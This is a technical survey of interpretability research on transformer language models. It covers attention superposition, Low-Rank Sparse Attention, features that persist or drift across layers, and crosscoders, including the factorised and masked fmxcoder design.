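A head's QK and OV circuits are separate matrices, but the model may still move particular information along particular routes. If it does, latents that capture the route and the content together should describe attention better than SAE latents, which capture only the content. Jermyn and colleagues compared these two kinds of latents in two ways.

Jermyn and colleagues took ordinary SAE latents and, in each context, followed the one head that moved each latent most. The multi-token latents looked slightly cleaner than these SAE latents. The comparison is hard to interpret because the SAE latents were restricted to one head in each context but could switch heads between contexts, which the multi-token latents can't do. The team had not yet tried moving SAE latents through all the heads.

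In one numerical comparison, a single-head transcoder was fitted to the activations of an encoder trained purely as an SAE. Its latents were much harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder with its own encoder, and many attended too broadly or had several meanings. Its fit was somewhat better when very few latents were active and the error was large, but otherwise about the same or substantially worse.

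They concluded that the QK and OV sides are probably coupled. The numerical result does not strongly support this, though, because an encoder trained for one objective will usually do worse on another, whether or not the model couples the two sides.

Jermyn and colleagues also used the latents to estimate how much information each behaviour moves. A skip-trigram needs only one OV dimension, because it writes one prediction, whereas induction needs many, because it has to copy almost any token. Each multi-token latent moves one dimension, so a behaviour with many dimensions should appear as a cluster of latents with the same head loadings but different content. They expected two distinct groups, many small clusters and a few large ones, but the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, however many clusters they set the algorithm to find. A dictionary trained on the value vectors of two layers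 gave a similar result, so the single-layer method had probably not blurred two distinct groups together.

This suggests that behaviours lie on a continuum, from moving a single property to copying large parts of the residual stream. But cluster size measures dimension only roughly, because two unrelated behaviours that use the same mixture of heads would fall into one cluster.

### The attention replacement layer

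Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues first tried a more ambitious design that could have done so. They trained a new attention layer with many more heads to reproduce the original layer's output, hoping that each new head would carry one attentional feature.

The new heads had to be simple, but not so simple that a behaviour such as induction would break into pieces. Jermyn and colleagues settled on a penalty for each head of the form

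[N(W_QK) × N(W_OV)]^β, with β between ½ and 1,

where N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A calculation with β = 0.75 and singular values of 1 shows how it works. One head that implements four independent skip-trigrams has a norm of 4 on each side, so its penalty is 16^0.75 = 8. Four heads with one skip-trigram each have a total penalty of only 4, so training favours splitting them. An induction head that matches on four dimensions and copies four also has a penalty of 8. Splitting it into four heads that each copy one dimension means repeating the matching circuit in every head, which raises the total to 4 × 4^0.75, or about 11.3. Training therefore favours keeping it whole.

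Some of the new heads implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues think the most likely cause was poor optimisation. They struggled to train large numbers of heads efficiently, and they had many possible loss functions and settings but no clear measure for comparing them. They still considered the approach feasible, though not easy, and turned to simpler experiments that each addressed one part of the problem.

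### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made a similar replacement layer work by fixing in advance some of what the penalty was meant to achieve. In their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), every head has a one-dimensional OV circuit. It reads a single number from each source token, averages these numbers with its attention weights, and writes the result along one direction:

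zₕ(i) = Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) (vₕ · xⱼ)

output(i) = Σₕ zₕ(i) oₕ, over the K heads with the largest z at token i.

Here vₕ is the direction that head h reads and oₕ is the direction it writes. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns its own query and key weights to compute the attention weights Aₕ. Training minimises the difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active per token | Separate QK circuits |
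|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

Lorsa has far fewer QK circuits than heads because the heads share them. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional QK circuits, but performance fell sharply when a QK circuit had fewer dimensions than an original head. Giving each of thousands of heads its own full-sized circuit would have taken too much compute, so in Pythia-160M each group of 64 heads shares one. Such a group is almost the same as an ordinary 64-dimensional head in which only some of the output dimensions are active at a time. He and colleagues still count the heads in a group separately because these heads often have related but distinct functions. In some groups, the functions have no clear connection.

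#### What Lorsa finds

He et al. recovered several kinds of head known from earlier research, including heads for induction, copying names and continuing sequences such as lists of numbers. The Lorsa versions are more specific. For example, one performs induction only for the word "you". It draws about equally on two of the original heads, and its attention depends mainly on query latents for the current token and key latents for a "you" that follows the same token. Attention-output dictionaries can also contain latents that combine several heads, but those latents have no single QK circuit to analyse in this way.

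In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a family of Lorsa heads for arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the final token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads identify the second number in the same way. One responds to numbers that end in 2, another to numbers from 55 to 99, and another to numbers from 38 to 63. Other Lorsa heads attend from every later token in a passage to words on one topic, such as the presidency, and may help the model stay on that topic. The conference version of the paper (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds induction heads that match characters within tokens rather than whole tokens.

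To measure interpretability, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight texts on which a head was most active and asked for a one-sentence explanation. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the head's activations on four other high-activation texts and four random ones. A parallel test used the contributions of the source tokens instead of the activations. Across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher than SAEs of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE latents, at least in a small model. Both scored lower in later layers.

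#### Limits of Lorsa

Lorsa's main weakness is that its heads share QK circuits, because a head with the same matching rule as 63 others may not be understandable on its own. These circuits are also as large as those of the original heads, so Lorsa does not make a high-dimensional match easier to explain. He et al. suggest that some behaviours may need several dimensions, since an induction head has to match on many different previous tokens.

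Luger et al. raise a related problem on the OV side. Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and attention-output dictionaries all write one direction per unit, so they split any behaviour that copies many kinds of content across units. The examples He et al. give from Pythia-160M include separate heads for induction on last names, abbreviations, Italian text and the token "ve", as well as three heads in one layer that handle abbreviations in parentheses. These heads may be parts of a few larger behaviours.

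Most Lorsa heads are inactive, as are most features in attention-output dictionaries. Lorsa reconstructs the layer's output less accurately than an SAE does, which is unsurprising because the SAE receives that output directly, while Lorsa has to predict it from the layer's input. The two methods tend to make large errors on the same tokens, in similar directions, so both may miss the same structure. He and colleagues did not find Lorsa heads that build on one another's queries or keys in early attempts, but they did trace induction through a two-layer model in which sparse components replaced both the attention and the MLP layers.

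### Does better compression reveal the model's own units?

The strongest quantitative evidence for attention superposition is that multi-token latents need two to four times fewer active units when they can combine heads. An improvement was almost guaranteed, because a latent that can combine heads can also use just one. Allowing combinations could therefore worsen the fit only if training failed. Only the size of the improvement is informative, and heads that merely resemble one another could also produce it.

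Suppose two heads read the same information s from an earlier token and write it in the same direction d. Their combined output is (A₁ + A₂) s d. A single latent that can mix heads reproduces this exactly. If the two attention patterns are identical, a latent tied to one head can do so too, by doubling its output. If the patterns differ somewhat, a dictionary that ties each latent to one head needs two active latents, even though each head's computation is complete and understandable by itself.

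Real models contain heads like this, such as the two layer-5 induction heads in GPT-2 small that need different amounts of repetition. A latent for the predicted token could combine them, and groups of two to four such heads could produce the whole improvement without any superposition. The single-head latents' attention to unrelated tokens is not conclusive either. A head with several roles has one attention pattern for all of them, so a latent tied to that head also picks up attention that belongs to its other roles. Mixing in other heads might partly cancel that attention. A useful control would run the same comparison on an artificial layer whose heads have overlapping patterns but separate, known behaviours.

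The Lorsa results are ambiguous in the same way. He et al. estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each Lorsa head, then counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90 per cent of the total contribution. One was enough for about half of the Lorsa heads, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (Elsewhere in the paper, they give the share of Lorsa heads that extend over several original heads as about 25 per cent, not half.) The 90 per cent threshold is strict, because a Lorsa head that gets 85 per cent of its output from one original head still counts as shared. The Lorsa head for "you", which draws equally on two original heads, is weak evidence for superposition, because both original heads perform induction on their own.

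He et al. also cite heads with several roles and the many heads that researchers have failed to interpret. Both would be just as common if heads had many roles but shared none of them. Attention-output latents that draw on several heads are more relevant, but they too could come from heads that do similar work.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides further evidence without fitting a dictionary to activations. It splits the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces that sum to the originals. For each input, training selects as few pieces as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same when the other pieces are weakened or deleted in any combination. An adversarial search looks for the most damaging combinations. This test is stricter than good reconstruction because it concerns what the model's own weights do. The paper reports that the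 pieces in attention layers usually extend over several heads.

That is better evidence that the model uses several heads together, but it does not establish superposition. The training objective doesn't reward keeping a piece within one head, so a single piece can span heads that respond to the same input, whether or not the layer has more behaviours than heads.

Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are examined together. The line-breaking heads in Haiku do not qualify, because each can be interpreted separately even though they carry out a complex computation together. They would also accept a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems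 to do something else when strongly active.

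## Features built, kept or rotated across layers

Layers can share work just as heads within a layer can. Separate dictionaries for each layer make this hard to detect, because a latent with much the same meaning at several neighbouring layers can have at least four explanations:

- An earlier layer wrote the feature, and it persists in the residual stream unchanged.
- The feature persists, but later layers rotate it, so its direction drifts.
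- One layer produces the feature weakly and the next layer amplifies it.
- Several layers each compute part of the feature, and only their sum is complete (cross-layer superposition).

Separate dictionaries for each layer duplicate features that persist across layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features present at five successive layers and a third, computed from them, present at the last three. Separate dictionaries need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features.

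Drift means that later layers have changed the feature's direction. For example, a layer that adds (−0.2, 0.6) to a feature with direction (1, 0) turns it to (0.8, 0.6), a rotation of about 37 degrees. Crosscoder experiments by Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such drift is common.

The table shows how strongly a feature might be present in the residual stream under each explanation. The last column shows its strength after a researcher has deleted what the layer 6 MLP contributed to it.

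| Explanation | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 | After layer 7, with the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drifts | 1 | 1, rotated | 1, rotated | 1, not rotated |
| Made, then amplified | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Computed jointly | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The feature's strength at each layer is the same under amplification and joint computation, so telling them apart requires deleting what layer 6 wrote. Layer 7 will then have nothing to amplify if it was amplifying layer 6's output, but it will still write its own half if it computes that half from earlier information. Lindsey and colleagues found many features that form gradually over several layers, and they note that either explanation would fit. In a real model, the deletion may give a less clear result because one layer can do some of both and other layers may compensate.

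### How two layers can work in parallel

Joint computation is possible because every layer adds its output to the same stream. Leaving out the attention layer between them, two successive MLPs turn the stream h into

h″ = h + MLP₁(h) + MLP₂(h + MLP₁(h)).

If the relevant neurons in MLP₂ do not respond to what MLP₁ has written, the last term reduces to MLP₂(h). The order of the two MLPs then does not matter, and together they act like one MLP with the neurons of both. Lindsey and colleagues call such layers "almost parallel branches" and consider the arrangement natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

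Suppose a model has to mark which of nine unrelated topics a text is about, with only three free neurons in each of two neighbouring MLPs. It can assign the topics to a grid:

| | MLP 2, neuron 1 | MLP 2, neuron 2 | MLP 2, neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 1, neuron 1 | violins | harbours | taxes |
| MLP 1, neuron 2 | snow | lemons | rivers |
| MLP 1, neuron 3 | engines | poems | mosques |

Each topic has its own direction in the stream, at right angles to the others. A neuron fires when any of the three topics in its row or column is present, and writes ½ along the direction of each. For a text about violins, one neuron in each MLP fires:

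| | Violins | Harbours, taxes | Snow, engines | Other four topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 writes | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| MLP 2 writes | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Each MLP has written half of the feature plus interference. A later layer can remove the interference by doubling each value, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 1 for violins and 0 for everything else. Six neurons can therefore mark nine topics but, as with ordinary superposition, only if the topics rarely occur together. A text about violins and lemons would also raise harbours and snow to 1.

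A dictionary trained on the output of MLP 1 can't have a latent for violins alone, because the output is identical for violins, harbours and taxes. At best it can have one latent for all three, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the violin direction (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Similarly, a dictionary trained on the output of MLP 2 can't separate violins from snow and engines. Adding more latents would not help, because neither output contains the information needed to single out violins.

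A residual-stream dictionary placed after both MLPs is trained on the sum, which is different for each topic. It could describe the nine sums with six latents for rows and columns, two active at a time, or with nine latents, one active at a time. The usual sparsity penalty is lower with nine, because the total activity is 1.41 instead of 1.73, so the dictionary has a latent for violins. But it would have the same latent if a single MLP had written the whole vector.

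Dictionaries trained on single-layer outputs can therefore miss a feature in cross-layer superposition altogether, while a residual-stream dictionary can represent it perfectly without showing that two layers built it.

### Matching latents by when they are active

The simplest way to study features across layers is to look for pairs of similar latents in existing dictionaries. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using residual-stream dictionaries with 24,576 latents per layer. Across 10 million tokens, they measured the correlation between each latent's activations and those of every latent in the next layer. They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95.

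Some latents persisted across several layers. A chain of latents for panic and fear ran through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80 per cent in the later layers.

A correlation does not depend on a latent's direction, and it does not change when the latent's activations are multiplied by a constant. A feature therefore counts as passed through whether it stays the same, drifts in direction or doubles in strength, so the method does not distinguish these three of the four explanations.

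It could also misclassify joint computation. In the grid example, if all nine topics are rare and equally common, the latent for violins, harbours and taxes after MLP 1 has a correlation of only about 0.58 with the violin latent after MLP 2, so the violin latent would count as new. The broader latent is also active whenever the violin latent is. Balcells and colleagues found real pairs of this general kind, such as a layer 2 latent for "evidence" in several contexts and a layer 4 latent for evidence in court. They describe this as specialisation, which may well be right, but half of a jointly computed feature could produce the same pattern.

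They also looked for latents that resemble logic gates. A layer 2 latent for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 latents were also active, one for Baltic places and the other for place names with a focus on Estonia. This resembles an AND gate, but the two descriptions overlap, so it is a weak example of combining separate facts. Deleting latents showed that a high correlation was only weakly related to a causal effect.

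A latent might seem to disappear because the next dictionary failed to learn its feature. To check this, Balcells and colleagues projected the next layer's reconstruction error onto the directions of latents that had disappeared, and found no sign of the features. This is good evidence that the dictionary did not leave out features that persisted unchanged, but weaker evidence about rotated ones, because they searched only along the old directions.

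A failed match also does not necessarily reflect a change in the model. Shi and colleagues list variation between training runs among the known failures of SAEs, so two dictionaries trained separately on the same layer would not match perfectly either. Their match rate would be a useful baseline for the 80 per cent figure.

### Matching latents by direction

Comparing the directions of latents should be better at separating persistence from drift. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies latents that respond to a single word, but it also matches decoder directions between adjacent layers. In GPT-2 small, 86.8 per cent of the latents at layer 0 had no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. From layer 1 to layer 2, the share without a match fell to 16 per cent, and at later steps 60 to 70 per cent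 of latents persisted. The researchers attribute the low persistence from layer 0 to layer 1 to the fact that layer 0 encodes the identity of the current token before attention has brought in information from other tokens.

These results seem to contradict those of Balcells and colleagues, who found that only a minority of latents persisted in the later layers of the same model. The main reason is probably that the thresholds differ. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.3 lets a feature rotate by up to about 73 degrees and still count as persistent, while a correlation of 0.95 is a much stricter requirement. Each percentage estimates how many of GPT-2's features persist only under its own definition of a match.

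Cho and colleagues also compared whole dictionaries. They took the 50 main directions of variation among each layer's decoder vectors and measured how well the subspaces spanned by these directions aligned between neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical).

| Model | Layers 0 to 1 | Layers 1 to 2 | Layers 2 to 3 | Average from layer 5 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
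| Gemma 2 2B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

In Gemma 2 2B, fewer than 5 per cent of latents in the later layers lacked a match, but the subspaces aligned only about half as well as in GPT-2. Drift would explain both findings, since a latent can pass the 0.3 threshold after a large rotation. The weaker alignment might also arise because 50 directions are a small part of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, or because the two models have different kinds of dictionary. Cho and colleagues also found that the effects of deleting a latent differed more between dictionary families than between model sizes within a family, so persistence statistics may depend on the family too.

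Meaning tended to persist across layers in the best-matched pairs of latents. In GPT-2, the verbal descriptions of the two latents in these pairs had a similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for other pairs. In Gemma, the similarities were 0.61 and 0.32. Latents for single words also persisted more than other latents.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches latents using only the dictionaries' weights. Match quality depended on how sparse the dictionaries were, and matching all the latents became harder when more than 100 were active at a time. Since the model was the same throughout, this directly suggests that a dictionary's settings influence how much seems to persist across layers.

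### One dictionary for every layer

Training a single dictionary on several layers avoids having to match latents afterwards. It also reduces the duplication that *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) criticises in large collections of separate SAEs, such as the 256 in Llama Scope.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one ordinary SAE on the residual-stream vectors from all of a model's layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Its reconstruction error was comparable to single-layer SAEs'. Because each latent has a fixed direction, a feature that persists unchanged should activate the same latent across layers. But on a single token, a latent was more likely to be active at only one layer.

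This is evidence against most features staying in the stream unchanged, but it doesn't show what happens to them instead. A single feature that rotates would activate one latent at layer 5 and another at layer 9, but so would two different features appearing in sequence. Even if a feature keeps its direction, its latent could stop activating because the dictionary uses a more specific one at the next layer.

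A shared rotation, in which the whole stream changes its coordinate system from layer to layer, seems unlikely to explain the result. The study tested for one with the "tuned lens", a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's vectors into the form the model uses at the end. Applying these maps before the encoder did not clearly increase the number of layers at which a latent was active. Individual features may still rotate separately, or they may really be short-lived. Because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, it may also fail to translate features that matter only to intermediate layers.

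Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers in 2021. Lindsey and colleagues explain that this approach treats two activations as the same feature if they have the same direction, whereas a crosscoder treats them as the same if they occur on the same data. A crosscoder can therefore follow a feature that rotates across layers, while a dictionary with fixed directions would split it into several features.

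### What one MLP adds to the stream

None of these comparisons separates what a layer inherits from what it adds. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) used three dictionaries to make that distinction in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. At layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they looked for triples of a latent s in the incoming residual stream, a latent u in the MLP's output and a latent t in the stream after the MLP. A triple scored highly if t was more active when s and u occurred together than their separate effects would predict. They then deleted u's contribution and measured the change in t.

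Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect, meaning that t changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. In 88 per cent of these, neither s nor u had a cosine similarity to t of 0.7 or more. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 still left 62 per cent without a match. In most of the strong triples, s was nearly at right angles to t, while u was moderately similar to it.

Simple persistence and simple amplification are poor explanations for these triples, because both require the incoming latent to point in roughly the same direction as t. But the results don't establish joint computation. In a smaller experiment on 4,096 high-ranking pairs, Droste and colleagues deleted s and measured the effect on u, which was strong in 92 per cent of the pairs. The MLP evidently used s to produce u, as expected of ordinary sequential computation. Two layers that build a feature in parallel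 could both depend on a shared earlier input, but showing this would require knowing which layers had produced s.

The geometry also suggests that many triples are incomplete. If s and u are at right angles and each has a cosine similarity below 0.4 with t, together they account for less than 0.4² + 0.4² = 32 per cent of the squared length of t's direction, and the rest comes from elsewhere. In addition, the Pythia dictionaries are TopK autoencoders, so deleting u could change t's activation just by changing which latents are among the k largest.

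In Gemma 3 4B, the directions were more informative. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. Of the 12,139 with strong effects, 54 per cent had both similarities below 0.7, and 19 per cent had both below 0.4. They present this as a preliminary check, and it does not establish how much the Pythia result depends on that model or its dictionaries.

### Value vectors from two layers

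The evidence closest to attention comes from an experiment by Jermyn and colleagues on an 18-layer model. They trained SAEs on value vectors, which contain the information heads can copy from each token. One SAE received the concatenated value vectors of all heads in layer 4, another those of layer 10, and a third those of both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those layers contained the clearest induction heads.

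Jermyn and colleagues compared the joint SAE with the two separate ones by adding up the L0 of the separate SAEs and combining their errors. The joint SAE did better across a wide range of sparsity penalties. It needed about half as many active latents for the same error, or had a normalised error about 0.3 lower for the same number. They consider this significant evidence of attention representations that extend across layers.

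The result is strong evidence that the two layers share content, but persistence alone could explain it. A value vector is a linear function of the residual stream, so a feature that an early layer writes can appear in the value vectors of both layer 4 and layer 10. If 20 such features are present on a token, two separate SAEs need 40 active latents in total, while a joint SAE needs 20. Complete duplication therefore halves the L0 without any joint computation.

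Drift and amplification would not remove the saving, because each latent in the joint SAE has its own direction and strength for each layer. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between any of the four explanations. The size of the improvement in error is also uncertain. Jermyn and colleagues added the separate errors and divided by √2, so two SAEs with an error of 0.3 each have a combined error of 0.42, while their average is 0.3. This favours the joint SAE unless they scaled its error in the same way.

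Attention outputs are a better place to look for computation that layers perform jointly, since they exclude what a layer receives unchanged from earlier layers. Jermyn and colleagues also tried dictionaries whose latents write to the attention outputs of several layers, for use in attribution graphs. These gave a better balance of error and sparsity than separate dictionaries for each layer's attention output, and somewhat simpler graphs. They consider this some evidence of cross-layer representations in attention outputs. But a later head could produce the same improvement by copying the same information again or strengthening what an earlier head wrote.

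### Known cases and unknown capacity

Researchers can most easily confirm that layers compute something jointly when they know the answer in advance. Shi and colleagues report that a 2025 method that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations recovered representations distributed over several layers in toy models. A successor method restricts each piece to a single weight matrix, so researchers have to reassemble any mechanism that spans several layers from its pieces.

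There is also no theory of how many features layers could hold in this way. The known capacity bounds apply to a single representation of a given width, such as the residual stream after one layer. Shi and colleagues found no published bound for features distributed across layers, and they point out that one would first have to define the joint representation whose width the bound would use. In the grid example, two MLPs with n free neurons each can mark n² topics, but only if each text contains at most one of those topics.

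## Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary for several layers at once. It has a single set of latents, and each latent has its own direction at every layer, so one latent can represent a feature that persists, grows or rotates across layers. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024, in a research note they described as preliminary.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

For one token, let hₗ be the activation at layer l. The crosscoder computes

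z = ReLU(Σₗ Uₗ hₗ + b) (the encoder)

ĥₗ = Dₗ z + cₗ (the decoder)

The encoder has a weight matrix Uₗ for every layer and adds up the results before applying the nonlinearity. Each latent therefore has one activation per token, and the decoder reconstructs all the layers from the same activations. With a single layer, these are the equations of an ordinary SAE. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖hₗ − ĥₗ‖² + λ Σₐ zₐ (Σₗ ‖dₐₗ‖)

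where dₐₗ is the direction that latent a writes at layer l. Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations beforehand so that all layers count about equally.

The penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its directions. It might seem more obvious to join the directions into one long vector and use that vector's length. The table compares the two penalties for a latent with an activation of 1.

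| Directions of the latent | Sum of lengths | Length of the joined vector |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 at one layer | 1 | 1 |
| Length 1 at one layer, 0.1 at another | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| Length 1 at each of four layers | 4 | 2 |

Four separate SAEs with one such latent each would have a total penalty of 4. The sum gives a crosscoder the same penalty, so its loss is comparable with that of a set of SAEs. If the penalty used the norm of the joined vector instead, a crosscoder would get a lower loss merely by spreading its latents over layers.

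In the middle row, adding a weak direction at a second layer raises the sum by 0.1 but barely changes the joined length, so only the sum penalizes weak directions much. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm this in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* for crosscoders that compare two models, where only the sum produces latents that belong to a single model. The joined length, however, gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active latents in the whole model, and Lindsey and colleagues prefer it when layer-specific latents don't matter.

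### Which layers a latent reads and writes

The version above is acausal, because a latent's activation can depend on layers later than those it helps reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues also describe two causal versions.

| Version | Each latent reads from | Each latent writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only activations that the model computes afterwards |

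A strictly causal crosscoder that predicts MLP outputs is a cross-layer transcoder.

The causal versions are meant for tracing computation. In the earlier example, separate dictionaries need 13 latents to represent three features, and ten of the links between those latents show only that a feature has persisted. An ideal crosscoder needs three latents, with links from two of them to the third. If a latent that reads from layer 10 responds to something that a layer 1 latent writes there, a researcher can attribute the response directly to layer 1, without following a chain of copies through the layers in between.

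### The 18-layer comparison

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model. They compared it with 18 separate SAEs, using the same λ throughout.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. Features at different layers must therefore be strongly correlated, so that one crosscoder latent can replace several SAE latents. However, a crosscoder latent needs weights for all 18 layers and takes about 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE latent. Lindsey and colleagues found that, at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

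The crosscoder's clearest advantage was in L0, the number of latents active on a token across the whole model. For the SAEs, this is the sum of the 18 individual L0 values, so a feature that persists through ten layers counts ten times. At the same reconstruction error, the crosscoder's L0 was far lower. *Crosscoder*, informal reading notes on the work, reports a 15- to 40-fold reduction. Removing exact duplicates could reduce L0 at most 18-fold, so the upper end of that range, if accurate, must also come from other differences between the dictionaries.

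In principle, researchers could get a similar saving by training separate SAEs and grouping latents that are active on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training varies from run to run.

Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, to save compute, gave results between those of separate SAEs and a full crosscoder, and no window size stood out as a good compromise. The weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the full crosscoder but needed three to four times as many latents for the same performance.

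### What the decoder norms and directions show

The length of a latent's direction at a layer, its decoder norm, indicates how strongly the latent contributes to that layer. In a random sample of 50 latents, Lindsey and colleagues found that most had norms that peaked at one layer and were smaller before and after it. The norm fell off suddenly for some latents, but for many others it declined gradually and was still substantial at most or all layers.

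The directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even between layers where the norm stayed high. Some latents kept nearly the same direction, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does not simply pass these features along unchanged. They caution that norms that change gradually across layers don't prove cross-layer superposition, and suggest that interpreting them would require analyzing the circuits.

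Another experiment suggests a source of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder whose latents read the residual stream just before an MLP layer and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those that wrote only to the stream, only to the MLP's output, or to both. In the last group, a latent's two output directions were only weakly similar on average. MLP layers may therefore relay many features without transforming them, but along a different direction.

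The latents that wrote only to the MLP's output may represent features that the MLP newly computed. Because their encoders read only from the stream before the MLP, researchers can calculate which earlier latents activated them. One of these latents responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its inputs were latents for particular words of this kind in particular contexts.

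*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for treating decoder norms as a measure of a feature's presence. The researchers applied crosscoders to 32 snapshots of a model taken during training instead of to its layers. If a feature is absent from a snapshot, including it in that snapshot's reconstruction increases both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so training the crosscoder should push the feature's decoder norm for that snapshot towards zero. They also used linear probes to check that the norms tracked the strength of features.

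A feature can have a low norm for a model that still represents it. When a crosscoder compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, the penalty can create latents that seem to belong only to the fine-tuned model even though the concept exists in both, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found for Gemma 2 2B. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trace a related problem to competition for a limited number of latents, which favours features that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving some latents for each model.

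A crosscoder trained on the layers of one model may have the same bias. A latent that helps reconstruct 18 layers can reduce the error far more than one that helps with a single layer, so a crosscoder with too few latents may miss features that are present in only a few layers.

### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Decoder norms show which layers a latent writes to, but not which layers its activation depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) argue that this difference hides a serious failure. They trained standard crosscoders on eight neighbouring middle layers of each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, then calculated two scores for each latent.

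Norm coherence uses the decoder norms Nₗ:

norm coherence = (Σₗ Nₗ) ÷ (maxₗ Nₗ)

It is 1 if the latent writes to only one layer and 8 if it writes equally strongly to all eight. Functional coherence replaces the norms with the effect of removing each layer from the crosscoder's input. Let z be the latent's normal activation and z₋ₗ its activation when the input from layer l is set to zero. Then

Sₗ = average of |z − z₋ₗ| ÷ z

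functional coherence = (Σₗ Sₗ) ÷ (maxₗ Sₗ)

For example, suppose a latent writes equally to four layers. Removing layer 3 reduces its activation by 90 per cent, and removing any one of the other layers reduces it by 10 per cent. Its norm coherence is 4, but its functional coherence is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about 1.3.

On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features and that their evenly spread norms are misleading.

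They blame two properties of the standard design. The weights for each layer are separate parameters, so nothing connects a latent's direction at one layer with its direction at the next. The loss also doesn't account for which layers a latent depends on, so a latent can rely on a single layer without penalty.

### Factorisation and random masking

Demou and colleagues propose a modified design, the fmxcoder, with a remedy for each problem.

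The encoder weights of a crosscoder form a block of numbers with three axes: the dimensions of the activation, the latents and the layers. The fmxcoder calculates each number from three small matrices,

weight(j, i, l) = trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ)

where Aⱼ belongs to dimension j, Bᵢ to latent i and Cₗ to layer l, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The decoder has the same form. All latents share the matrices Aⱼ and Cₗ, so an update prompted by one latent at one layer also changes the weights of other latents and layers. This method is a tensor factorisation, specifically a "tensor ring".

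The other change is random masking. During training, each layer's input to the fmxcoder has a 5 per cent chance of being set to zero, separately for each token, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct the original activations of all eight layers. A latent that draws on several layers may still work when one of them is missing, whereas a latent that depends on only that layer fails.

Functional coherence stayed at about 2 when Demou and colleagues used factorisation or masking alone, and roughly doubled when they combined the two.

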